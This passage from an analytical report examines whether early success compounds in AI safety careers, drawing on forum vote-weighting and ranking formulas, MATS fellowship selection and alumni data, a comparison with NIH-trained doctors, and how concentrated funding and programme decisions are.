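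Of the four sites, Wikipedia most resembles a career, because the award went to a person for their work in general. The editors were already in the most productive 1%, which may be why the award added only nine percentage points. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said that help had much more effect on people who started with very little. But the measures of success differed so much across the four sites that comparing them is risky.

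Van de Rijt and his colleagues also tested whether a bigger head start would help more. On Kickstarter, 32% of the projects that got nothing from the researchers attracted a later donation, compared with 74% of those that got one donation and 87% of those that got four (quoted in Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). The difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not be able to produce extreme inequality.

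That conclusion is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it. A percentage can't go above 100, so once a single donation had raised the figure to 74%, three more had little room to raise it further. The total money raised would be a better measure of runaway success. Diminishing returns are also compatible with strong compounding. In the Pólya urn, a first red draw raises the expected final share of red by as much as the next three red draws combined.

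The original experiment's evidence was weakest on Change.org, where twelve early signatures did not significantly raise the rate at which people signed a petition. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues ran a larger experiment there, posting 400 petitions that differed only in small, controlled ways and giving them a wider range of early signatures. The more signatures a petition started with, the more people signed it afterwards.

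### How the forums count votes

On LessWrong, users earn karma when other people vote for what they write, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Users can cast an ordinary vote or hold the button down to cast a strong one. A page by jimrandomh and others gives the full scale of vote strengths, which is the same as the one on the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page.

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
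|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 13 points |

Weighting votes by karma is a form of cumulative advantage, since people whose posts were popular have more say over which posts become popular next. But vote strength grows much more slowly than karma, which greatly weakens the effect. A user with 10,000 points has a strong vote only three times as powerful as that of a user with 100.

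A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* objected that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. On the EA Forum this was only a theoretical maximum, because according to another commenter nobody there had even the 25,000 karma needed for a 10-point vote. Supporters of weighted voting reply that people with high karma tend to have good judgement about posts, and that on sites with equal votes, a crowd of newcomers can decide what does well whenever something spreads widely. Both sides could be right, since experienced users may be better at recognising good work and also too fond of the kind of work that made them popular.

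Readers can cast a separate vote on whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. This probably helps people with unpopular views, as long as readers judge quality and agreement separately.

Only approved members can publish directly on the Alignment Forum. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where newcomers normally start. Membership may itself impress readers, so they may judge an Alignment Forum post partly by its author's existing status.

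### What one strong vote does to a new post

LessWrong sorts the newest posts on its front page with the algorithm from Hacker News, a site for technology news, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. A post's place depends on its karma and its age. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the formula that Hacker News used at the time:

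score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

The site then multiplied the result by any penalties. LessWrong may use different numbers, so the following example shows only how this kind of formula works. In it, points are votes minus one.

Suppose a newcomer's post is two hours old and has 4 points, and there are four other posts on the page.

| Post | Points | Age | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
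| A | 40 | 6 hours | 0.45 | 1st |
| B | 25 | 5 hours | 0.40 | 2nd |
| C | 70 | 10 hours | 0.34 | 3rd |
| The newcomer's post | 4 | 2 hours | 0.25 | 4th |
| D | 150 | 24 hours | 0.16 | 5th |

If another new user upvotes the newcomer's post, its score rises to 0.30 and it stays in fourth place. If someone with 10,000 karma strongly upvotes it instead, it reaches 13 points and a score of 0.64 and moves to first place.

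If none of the posts received any more votes, the post with the strong vote would lose first place after a little over two hours and be fourth again after six. The vote therefore gives the newcomer a few hours in front of more readers. The post may stay near the top much longer if those readers like it, but otherwise the vote will hardly have mattered. Without the strong vote, the post would have dropped to last place in those six hours, perhaps before many people had seen it.

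The advantage depends on how quickly the formula discounts old posts. With 1.2 instead of 1.8, the newcomer's post would start in fifth place, and the same strong vote would lift it only to third.

Other parts of the site weaken the effect of early votes. In 2024 LessWrong changed the default list for logged-in users to one in which half of the posts are recommendations. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* explains that half of these recommendations are more than a year old, and only a fifth are less than 30 days old. The team set these proportions after the algorithm kept choosing the posts most likely to attract clicks. An overlooked post may therefore get a second chance, though the algorithm presumably doesn't choose old posts at random. Users of the site's feed can also decide how much of each kind of content to see, as comments on *LessWrong Feed* show.

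LessWrong also raises the rank of posts about rationality and how the world works, a rule the team introduced when AI posts seemed set to crowd out everything else. A newcomer writing about AI safety may therefore need more votes than someone writing about history to rank as high.

### Why the results may not carry over

None of the experiments above took place on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how much of a post's karma there comes from early luck. The effect could be larger on these forums, because one vote can be worth many points and because readers see the author's name, which can change their judgement of the work a good deal, as the experiments with reviewers showed. It could also be smaller, because someone who spends twenty minutes reading a technical post can judge it by more than its score.

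Some readers also vote in a way that works against compounding. One LessWrong user has said they feel less inclined to vote for a post that already has plenty of votes, even if they like it, because it is already getting enough attention on the site. If most people voted like this, a post that got nine extra points in its first hour would attract fewer votes later and finish with about the score it would have had anyway. The corrections to the fake down-votes on the news site may have worked similarly.

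The forums could measure how early votes affect later ones. They already test new features on random groups of users, and the EA Forum began one recommendation system with 10% of its users. They could hide the scores of a random half of new posts for a day. If early votes sway later ones, karma should end up more unequal among the posts with visible scores. An EA Forum user has suggested hiding both the karma and the author for about the first 24 hours, and the same experiment could test this by also hiding the authors of some of the posts with hidden scores.

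### From a forum post to a career

A post can help its author get a fellowship or job in two ways, and early votes matter much more for one than the other.

An applicant can link to a forum post in an application. The selector can read the post and assess it, so its score matters only if the selector sees the score and lets it influence their judgment. A post that nobody noticed when it came out may help an applicant as much as a popular one.

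A mentor may instead come across a post before its author has applied for anything, and remember the name or get in touch. Early votes could matter a great deal here because they affect whether the post is still visible when the mentor is reading. The mentor may then reasonably favour that author over an equally good one whose post dropped off the front page, so a small difference in votes could become a difference in careers. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people tell stories about the posts that got them noticed but not about good posts that mentors never saw.

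A selector could also use karma to assess applicants. A former MATS fellow suggested that fellowships need something besides academic, coding and machine learning experience, and mentioned "something like LessWrong karma" that would be harder to game.

Karma can be gamed, because people can ask friends to vote for them and write about whatever attracts the most voters. Fifty posts with 20 karma each have the same total as five posts with 200 each, although they suggest a different kind of researcher. Specialised work tends to score lower even when it's excellent, because only a small part of the audience can follow it. On the EA Forum, votes from before late 2018 counted for one point each, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

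The worst songs in MusicLab rarely did well, which suggests that a very high score is some evidence that a post isn't bad. A low score gives a selector less information on a forum than in MusicLab, where participants could see all 48 songs at once. A forum post can disappear from the front page with 4 points because hardly anyone opened it.

The best argument for forums is that they let outsiders show their work. Someone who went to an unknown university and has never met an AI safety researcher can publish an experiment and have experts point out its mistakes within hours. No committee has to admit them first, and the post is still available when they apply for something a year later. A post is also closer to a researcher's work than a degree or a reference. For people disadvantaged by the usual signals, even a noisy vote on their work may be an improvement.

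Forums probably widen access, but a post's chances still depend partly on whom its author knows. Someone already in the field can send a draft to colleagues, who may improve it before publication and vote for it afterwards, while an outsider's first readers are strangers. Writing also takes time, which people with demanding jobs or no savings may not have.

Ability could also explain why people who write popular posts win fellowships. To find out whether the posts themselves helped, researchers could compare authors who happened to post on crowded days with authors who posted on quiet ones. The number of other good posts that day has little to do with a post's quality, although experienced authors may choose their day more carefully. If those who posted on quiet days later won more fellowships, visibility itself would have helped them.

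## What AI safety fellowships lead to and what their selectors reward

Someone who gets noticed for a forum post usually still has to apply for a fellowship. The most detailed public data on who gets in cover MATS's summer 2026 cohort. Mentors picked applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation much more often than other applicants, and repeat applicants more often than first-time ones. Most former fellows who answer surveys now work in AI safety. But no programme seems to have published what happened to similar applicants it rejected, so it is hard to say how much the fellowships helped.

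All the evidence from AI safety is descriptive. The closest causal study compares matched American doctors who applied to train at the NIH during the Vietnam War.

### Where the selection data come from

The data come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. It has no named author and hasn't been peer reviewed. It isn't on MATS's own website, so it's unclear whether MATS endorses it. Some of its written conclusions contradict its tables, and where they do, the tables are more reliable. MATS's own statements are less detailed but are consistent with it on the basics. MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants, and the analysis gives 5.7% for summer 2026.

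That summer, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and then scored the rest. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 people reached the last stage, where they applied to individual streams. The streams ranked 189 of them, which meant at least one mentor was willing to consider working with each. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

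The scoring itself gave an advantage to people already in the field. For applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental research on AI systems, research skills made up half of the total score. The grader multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants both scored 3 for research skills, one from work on AI safety and the other from work in biology, the first would keep the 3 and the second would drop to 1.8. This would lower the second applicant's total by 0.6, a large penalty given that the average total for first-time applicants was only about 1.5.

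This is cumulative advantage, though it may be sensible. A fellow has only twelve weeks, and someone who needs six of them to learn the subject will probably finish less research.

### Referees from inside the field

Each applicant could name up to two referees. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI tool to sort the referees by where they worked.

| Where at least one referee worked | Applicants with such a referee | Share of them that streams ranked | Share of all other applicants that streams ranked |
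|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

(The written takeaways claim that government referees went with lower chances, but the table shows the opposite.)

The gap between applicants with and without an AI safety referee is somewhat exaggerated, because the second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee. Many of them had probably left the process before they had to supply one, and streams ranked only three of them. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with an AI safety referee, which is still more than double the rate of about 8.9% for the other applicants once those 412 are excluded.

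A referee who works in AI safety may give mentors real information about an applicant or just a name they recognise. The referee may also make no difference, because applicants who have one have usually worked with an AI safety organisation and might win a place on that experience alone.

The analysis includes a regression meant to show what referees add beyond the rest of the application, but its only variables are the kinds of referee and the number of referees. In it, AI safety referees were the strongest kind among applicants who reached the last stage, but it doesn't compare people with equal experience or skill.

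Programmes openly ask for good references. An older version of MATS's advice to applicants called references from known researchers and other reputable people ["significant signals of fit"]. MATS now asks for "credible references". Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new fellowship requires letters of reference but no particular academic credentials. The lack of a credential requirement helps people without a prestigious degree, but only if they know someone who can write a convincing letter. GovAI, which runs AI governance fellowships, also has a form for suggesting candidates, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

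A contact in the field seems to help a lot, but most successful applicants had no referee from an AI safety organisation (140 of the 189 whom MATS streams ranked).

### People who apply again

About a quarter of the applicants had applied to MATS before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* gives their results.

| Group | Returning applicants that streams ranked | First-time applicants that streams ranked | Ratio | Gap |
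|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 15.2% (86 of 567) | 6.2% (102 of 1,633) | 2.4 | 9 points |
| Empirical applicants who reached the last stage | 25.9% (72 of 278) | 14.6% (75 of 513) | 1.8 | 11 points |

At the last stage, the ratio between returning and first-time applicants gets smaller, but the gap in percentage points gets wider. In the written takeaways, the gap narrows at this stage and comes mostly from the earlier ones, but the tables suggest that mentors contributed at least as much. About 49% of returning applicants reached the last stage as empirical applicants, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. The streams then ranked 1.8 times as large a share of the returning group. These ratios are approximate because the analysis is inconsistent about how many empirical applicants got that far (791 here but 638 in its overview of the stages).

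At the last stage, returning applicants and first-timers had almost the same average score from the central review, 2.51 and 2.44 respectively. So mentors were responding to something the score didn't capture. Perhaps returning applicants had learned which streams suited them, or had improved in ways the rubric didn't measure. Some mentors may also have remembered them from an earlier round.

Regardless of what the mentors saw, the figures don't show that reapplying improves a person's chances. People who reapply are probably not typical of those who failed the first time, as with the near misses who reapplied for grants. Applicants who reached the interviews have more reason to return than those MATS rejected at the first stage. The form also asked only whether people had applied before, so the returning group could include people who had turned down an offer.

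One such applicant describes the process in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. After rejections in earlier rounds, they interviewed with twelve mentors and five accepted them, which they later learned was unusual. They concluded that AI safety research experience matters ["a fair bit"], especially when it is close to the mentor's own interests. They took another opportunity instead of joining MATS. MATS encourages people to reapply. It says earlier applications don't count against them and that it routinely accepts people after many attempts.

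### Earlier activities and earlier mentors

MATS advises applicants to gain experience through research programmes such as SPAR and bootcamps such as ARENA. But *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of AI safety activities applicants had already done barely predicted which of them the streams ranked.

It measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher number than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, counting ties as half. A useless predictor has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For the number of activities, the AUC was 0.525, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.501 to 0.547.

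This is weaker evidence against compounding than it looks, because the analysis counted how many kinds of activity people had ticked on a form. A competitive fellowship would count the same as a short online course. The result suggests that doing many kinds of activity doesn't help much, but it can't show whether one prestigious programme does. The length of people's involvement was a slightly better predictor, with an AUC of 0.597, though only 1,235 people gave usable answers.

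Applicants' agreement with MATS's views better predicted whether streams ranked them. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this test and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Applicants can learn the usual views from a free course, so the test may just reward preparation. It could also reward people who already talk to AI safety researchers, and penalise a few who had thought carefully and disagreed.

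*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the clearest sign that earlier access can matter. One mentor had previously trained 23 of the applicants. Nine of them passed the central scoring, and streams ranked five (56%). The other fourteen fell below the cut-off, but streams still ranked eight (57%). Another 892 empirical applicants also fell below the cut-off but had no special route forward, and no stream ranked any of them.

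The generous reading is that the mentor had watched these people do research, which is probably a better guide than a model's score of a written application. If so, the eight deserved their places and the cut-off gave the wrong result for them. The other reading is that the eight may have got through because they had access to the mentor, who runs a separate selection process. Some of the 892 might have done equally well in front of a mentor, but they had no way to reach one.

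Both explanations could be true, and the data can't separate them. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for eight out of fourteen runs from 33% to 79%. It is unclear how far below the cut-off the fourteen scored, because the text gives the cut-off as 0.00, which can't be right when their average score was 2.12. One useful test would be to have mentors who had never met the trainees judge the trainees' work with names removed, alongside work by some of the 892.

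MATS's page for the summer 2026 programme gives another example of this kind of access. One mentor planned to interview people who had taken part in another mentor's research sprint but hadn't got a place with that mentor. The sprint is a serious test of ability, so this may be an efficient way to find good people, but it also gives those participants a second chance that other rejected applicants don't get.

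### Whether the chosen fellows do better

MATS mentors rate their fellows on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals. These ratings are the best available check on whether selectors reward the right things, but mentors tend to give a fellow similar marks on all four, so the ratings mostly reflect one overall impression.

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at the cohort before summer 2026. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, reviewers' application scores explained 18.3% of the variance in mentor ratings, and adding whether the fellow had an AI safety referee left that figure unchanged. The reviewers had apparently already accounted for anything useful in the referee's affiliation.

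This is somewhat reassuring. If selectors had been choosing well-connected people over better ones, fellows with AI safety referees should have done worse than the others during the fellowship, but if anything they did slightly better. However, a mentor who was impressed by a referee in the application may still be impressed when rating the fellow. A few people could also have got in mainly through their connections without it showing in the average.

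*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well features recorded from whole applications predicted mentor ratings. They explained 8% of the variance in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after that. The paper's takeaways list the figure as under 25% in every cohort, which contradicts its table. Some of this is noise, because each analysis covered only 55 to 67 fellows. Among 55 people, seven meaningless features would on average explain about 13% of the variance, so the true figures for the last two cohorts are probably lower.

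Low figures are to be expected even if the selection works well, because mentors only rate the people MATS admitted. Suppose an application score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, explaining 25% of the variance, and MATS admits the top tenth by score. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among fellows is about 41% of what it was among applicants. Everything else that affects performance, such as how well the project suits them, varies as much as before. The correlation among fellows therefore falls to about 0.23, and the score explains only about 5% of the variance in their performance. The real drop is probably smaller, since MATS doesn't admit strictly by score.

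Collider bias can make a useful test look useless if selectors accept one strength in place of another. Suppose 400 people apply, coding skill adds one point to performance, and research judgement adds two.

| Strengths | Applicants | Performance | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and judgement | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| Judgement only | 100 | 2 | Yes |
| Coding only | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | No |

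Good coders average 2 points among all applicants, and the others average 1. Among those admitted, both groups average 2, because everyone admitted without coding skill has good judgement. A researcher with data only on the fellows would conclude that coding skill doesn't matter.

The MATS data contain a similar pattern. In three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted admission fairly well (an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no correlation with mentor ratings. The unnamed author recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak, because the same pattern would appear even if coding skill mattered a lot.

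*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has the same problem. Eighty-seven applicants to a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI completed a five-hour engineering test, and their central scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with their test results. As the analysis notes, everyone who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection. The confidence interval (−0.17 to 0.26) is also consistent with a modest relationship.

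### What MATS alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on making AI systems safe, and another 29% were doing independent research on it.

The people who didn't reply may have been doing worse. Of about 157 alumni, 72 replied, and 56 of those (78%) worked in the field. The true share would be 36% if none of the others worked in the field and 90% if all of them did. It is presumably somewhere in the middle, but the survey doesn't narrow it down much.

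MATS has since published figures for all its alumni, reporting that 75% of those from before 2026 now work in the field. An earlier announcement gave 80% for those from before 2025. In 2024, MATS was also looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the later figures come from that work, they should have less response bias. The drop could mean that the 2025 fellows have had less time to find jobs.

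But even a perfect count of where alumni work would lack a comparison group. If 75% of fellows work in AI safety and 70% of the strongest rejected applicants do too, MATS changed few careers. If only 30% of those applicants do, it probably changed many.

Surveys avoid this problem by having alumni report what MATS did for them. In 2024, 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. That figure combines alumni who thought this likely with those who only thought it possible. When asked how MATS had helped with job applications, 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them achievements employers could easily recognise. Only 8% said it hadn't contributed.

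A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* puts the number of alumni at about 446, which would make the response rate about 28%, or slightly higher if that count includes people who finished after the survey. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis, lists what alumni thought had helped them.

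| How MATS helped | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni named skills more often than anything else, but the takeaways say that connections and a stronger résumé dominate the list and that skills came up less often. The takeaways are partly right if the résumé, connections and reference are counted together, since they account for 75 of the 126 answers. All three can help someone get a job without making them a better researcher, although a reference may also reflect real ability.

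People are also poor judges of why they succeeded. They can easily remember an introduction that led to an interview, but it is much harder for them to notice that three months with a good mentor made the interview go better. Alumni may also like to think they got the job on skill.

The same analysis gives the share of respondents linked to a leading AI company as 100% for one recent cohort and at least 50% for every other cohort, which is probably wrong. Those figures are hard to reconcile with MATS's follow-up of 18 of the 36 people who took its extension in 2024, about five months after it ended. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Eleven of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. MATS had selected all 18 twice, so early success did not guarantee further success.

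### Extensions and second fellowships

The biggest barrier at MATS is getting in. About 6% of applicants received an offer in summer 2026, while MATS says it has recently accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension. MATS bases that decision on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of the fellows' work, and about 75% of fellows continue. On those figures, the average fellow gets between seven and a half and twelve months of supported research, including the first three, so someone who narrowly misses a place loses much more than the initial twelve weeks. The high acceptance rate for extensions is partly to be expected, because those applicants have already been through a demanding selection.

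In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, to see how often people go on to other programmes. Of the fellows, 139 (21.5%) had held at least one other fellowship. Eighty had held one before and 72 after, which implies that 13 had done both.

| Programme | Profiles | Held another fellowship before | Held another fellowship after |
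|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People seem to use some programmes, especially ERA, as a step towards others. Clay found 13 direct links between ERA and GovAI, and 13 between MATS and SPAR. But few fellows had held an earlier fellowship, which surprised him, and he concluded that programmes mostly take people from outside the existing fellowship network. That counts against the idea that the same small group keeps winning fellowships.

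Clay's data cover only people who got in, though, so they don't show how many applicants had held an earlier fellowship, which is needed to tell whether one helps. If 15% of MATS applicants had held one, the 15.1% among its fellows would mean no advantage. If only 5% had, those applicants would have been about 3.4 times as likely to get in as the others.

A second fellowship may also mean that someone is stuck. Some people in the 2024 MATS extension wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option. A commenter on Clay's post saw a second fellowship more positively, as extra funding and mentoring for people who need six months to change careers instead of three.

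Clay used only LinkedIn profiles, so his data leave out many alumni. His 218 MATS profiles, for example, cover about half of that program's alumni. People who left the field may be less likely to list their fellowship, and he thinks people often omit less competitive ones. His sample also included current fellows, who hadn't had time to do another fellowship. He estimated that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but called this a rough figure, based on AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety work. He left open how many of them would have entered the field without a fellowship.

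### What other programmes count

Other programmes measure different things, so comparing their success rates is risky. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced papers or other public work, which measures output during the programme rather than later careers. A fellow with four months, an expert mentor and about $15,000 a month of computing would be expected to produce something, and many rejected applicants might have done so with the same support.

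According to *Field Building Analysis*, 37% of the 342 alumni of BlueDot's 2022 course now work full-time on AI safety, which is about 127 people. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of them, or about 6% of all alumni, would not be doing so without the course. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the page is a third-party wiki and the 20 is an estimate. Still, the gap between them is a good reason to be careful with conversion rates from programmes that don't estimate how many of their alumni would have entered the field anyway.

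*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, is more optimistic. It argues that surveys and many conversations with people in the field suggest that past programmes had large and predictable effects on them. Those people are the ones who stayed in the field, and Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes. Coefficient Giving has probably seen more of this evidence than anyone else, so the claim deserves some weight, but the evidence lacks a comparison group, as the alumni surveys do.

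Whether a fellowship changes people's careers may be the wrong test of its value. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has written that the programme prioritises helping people progress faster over persuading them to enter the field, because it takes a long time to produce a researcher and many drop out on the way. Even if many fellows would have entered the field regardless, the programme could still be worthwhile by helping them start a year earlier or do better work. But then the share of alumni in AI safety would be a poor measure of its effect, and one would have to compare how quickly fellows and similar non-fellows entered the field.

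### Doctors who trained at the NIH

The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from medicine. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975 to the NIH's Associate Training Programs, which gave young doctors a relatively short but intense period of research. It compared the doctors who attended with those who passed the first screening but whom the NIH didn't select, after adjusting for differences in their records. The rejected doctors are a much better comparison group than doctors in general, because they had also wanted to go and had impressed the selectors once.

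The doctors who attended were twice as likely to choose research careers, and they published more and won more grants, according to NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019). Many alumni became leaders of academic medicine in the United States, and some of the people they trained also became successful researchers.

The training also seems to have had a lasting effect on the kind of research the doctors did. Alumni had a distinctive style that connected laboratory work with treating patients, and it became a model for later doctors who did research. This suggests that the doctors learned something, because a famous name on a CV might bring someone jobs and grants but wouldn't obviously change how they do research. However, the NIH may also have picked people who already preferred this kind of research.

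This was a matched comparison, so it can't account for any promise the NIH saw in applicants that their records didn't show. Young doctors also faced the draft, and Azoulay and colleagues describe how recruiters toured medical schools explaining the options. Some applicants may have cared more about avoiding Vietnam than about research, so the programme may have had more scope to change their plans than a fellowship has with people who already want to work on AI safety. Some of the rejected doctors may also have ended up in the military, which could have set back their research careers and made the programme look better than it was.

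The doctors probably also spent far longer at the NIH than the twelve weeks of a MATS fellowship, so a fellowship's effect is likely smaller.

MATS could run a similar study of its own applicants. In summer 2026, streams ranked the 126 people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list, and MATS has the central scores for many of them. In two or three years, it could look up what people in both groups are doing, including anyone on the waiting list who later got a place. With groups this small, MATS could reliably detect only a difference in employment of about 20 percentage points or more from a single cohort, so it would have to combine several cohorts to find a smaller effect.

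## Why a small, fast-growing field may compound more or less

For a newcomer without contacts, early success probably compounds more in AI safety than in academic science. Most of the money comes from a few funders, experienced mentors are scarce, and employers want people whom someone they trust has already worked with. Other factors work against compounding: the number of places is growing fast, experienced people are arriving from other fields, and anyone can read much of the research and code. The evidence from AI safety here is all descriptive, drawn from surveys, interviews, job counts and individual people's estimates, so it can suggest whether success compounds more or less, but not by how much.

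### When results from science should carry over

The studies of scientists found large effects in some places and small ones in others, and these differences suggest what to look for in AI safety.

Early success should matter more where later selectors treat it as evidence of merit. Dutch committees did, and the gap between narrow winners and near misses was much larger there than at the six funders in the replication. AI safety programmes also do this. MATS, for example, gave applicants lower scores if their research experience was in a distant field.

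Rejection should do more harm where people have nowhere else to apply. Applicants who narrowly missed ERC grants seem to have found other funders. AI safety has few funders, although it now has more than twenty research fellowships.

Status probably also matters more where selectors can't easily judge the work, as the HHMI results suggested. Most applicants for a first fellowship have few papers or none, so selectors have to rely more on referees, universities and earlier programmes.

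The grant studies compare people who competed for the same places under the same conditions, so they can't show what happens when a field doubles in size within a few years. Evidence from science therefore offers less guidance on growth than on other factors.

### How concentrated the money is

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and what it expects them to give in 2026.

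| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of these four would fall from 82% to 59%. Its true share is lower in both years, because the table leaves out smaller funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, put $34 million into AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The 2026 column is a forecast, and an ambitious one, because Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

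*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that concentration should be judged by how much grantees rely on a funder, and that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost anyone else. Longview is an exception, having given about a seventh as much in 2025. Grantees probably still rely heavily on their funders, since in Clay's rough classification of former fellows, most of those still in AI safety worked at nonprofits, which usually depend on donors.

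However, a field with a single funder can still have many organisations judging candidates. Coefficient Giving's 226 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, so most presumably went to organisations, which then chose their own fellows and staff. The funder has more influence over which programmes exist and how many places they have than over who gets those places.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of the published evidence, cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. He says they are so short of time that they miss promising opportunities. This is likely to hurt unknown applicants more than people a grantmaker has already met.

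### What happens when programmes agree

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five programmes, and each programme accepts 5% of them. That rate is the top of the 1% to 5% range that Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, gives for programmes like its own.

If five programmes each accept 5% of applicants and decide independently, a person who applies to all five has a 23% chance of at least one place (1 − 0.95⁵). If the programmes always agree, the chance is still 5%.

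Real programmes are presumably in between. Suppose 200 of the applicants look strong to every programme and the other 800 don't. Each programme accepts 20% of the strong-looking group and 1.25% of the rest, so its overall acceptance rate is still 5%.

| How the programmes choose | Offers made | People with at least one offer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 250 | 226 (23%) |
| With partly shared judgement | 250 | 183 (18%): 134 of the 200 who look strong, 49 of the other 800 |
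| With complete agreement | 250 | 50 (5%) |

Partial agreement between programmes barely changes the overall chance of getting in, but it strongly affects who gets in. Someone who looks strong has a 67% chance of at least one offer, compared with 6% for everyone else. Rejections also become more informative. An applicant whom four programmes have turned down has about a 3% chance at the fifth, even if the fifth knows nothing about the other four.

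The programmes' agreement is fair if the 200 look strong because they are better researchers, but it may be unfair if they look strong because all five programmes recognise the same few referees, since one referee's mistake can then count five times.

Agreement between programmes about which applicants are best also matters less if the programmes run at the same time and use waiting lists. If five programmes with 50 places each made offers to the same 50 people, each person could accept only one, and the other 200 places would go to the next people on the lists. If the programmes ran one after another, the same 50 people could take a place in each. Waiting lists help only if programmes fill their places, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

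No programme seems to have published how often its admissions decisions match those of other programmes. There is some reason to expect agreement, because the programmes see much of the same material. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant who spent about 22 hours applying to MATS advises others to polish their MATS answers, since most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused. MATS also requires two references, and a newcomer may have only two people to ask, so other programmes that want references may hear from the same people.

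The field may soon share information about rejections as well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a database where programmes could see why others had turned someone down, and reports that people are already building one. It could help applicants who were narrowly rejected, because a second programme would learn that the first had liked them. But rejections don't currently appear on a CV, and a database would also show later programmes when an earlier one had a low opinion of an applicant.

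Other changes should make the programmes' decisions more varied. OpenAI started a pilot fellowship in September 2026, and MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. *Talent Constraints* also points out that even similar programmes such as MATS and Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, can have different criteria, so someone who doesn't suit one may suit the other.

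### What hiring managers say they want

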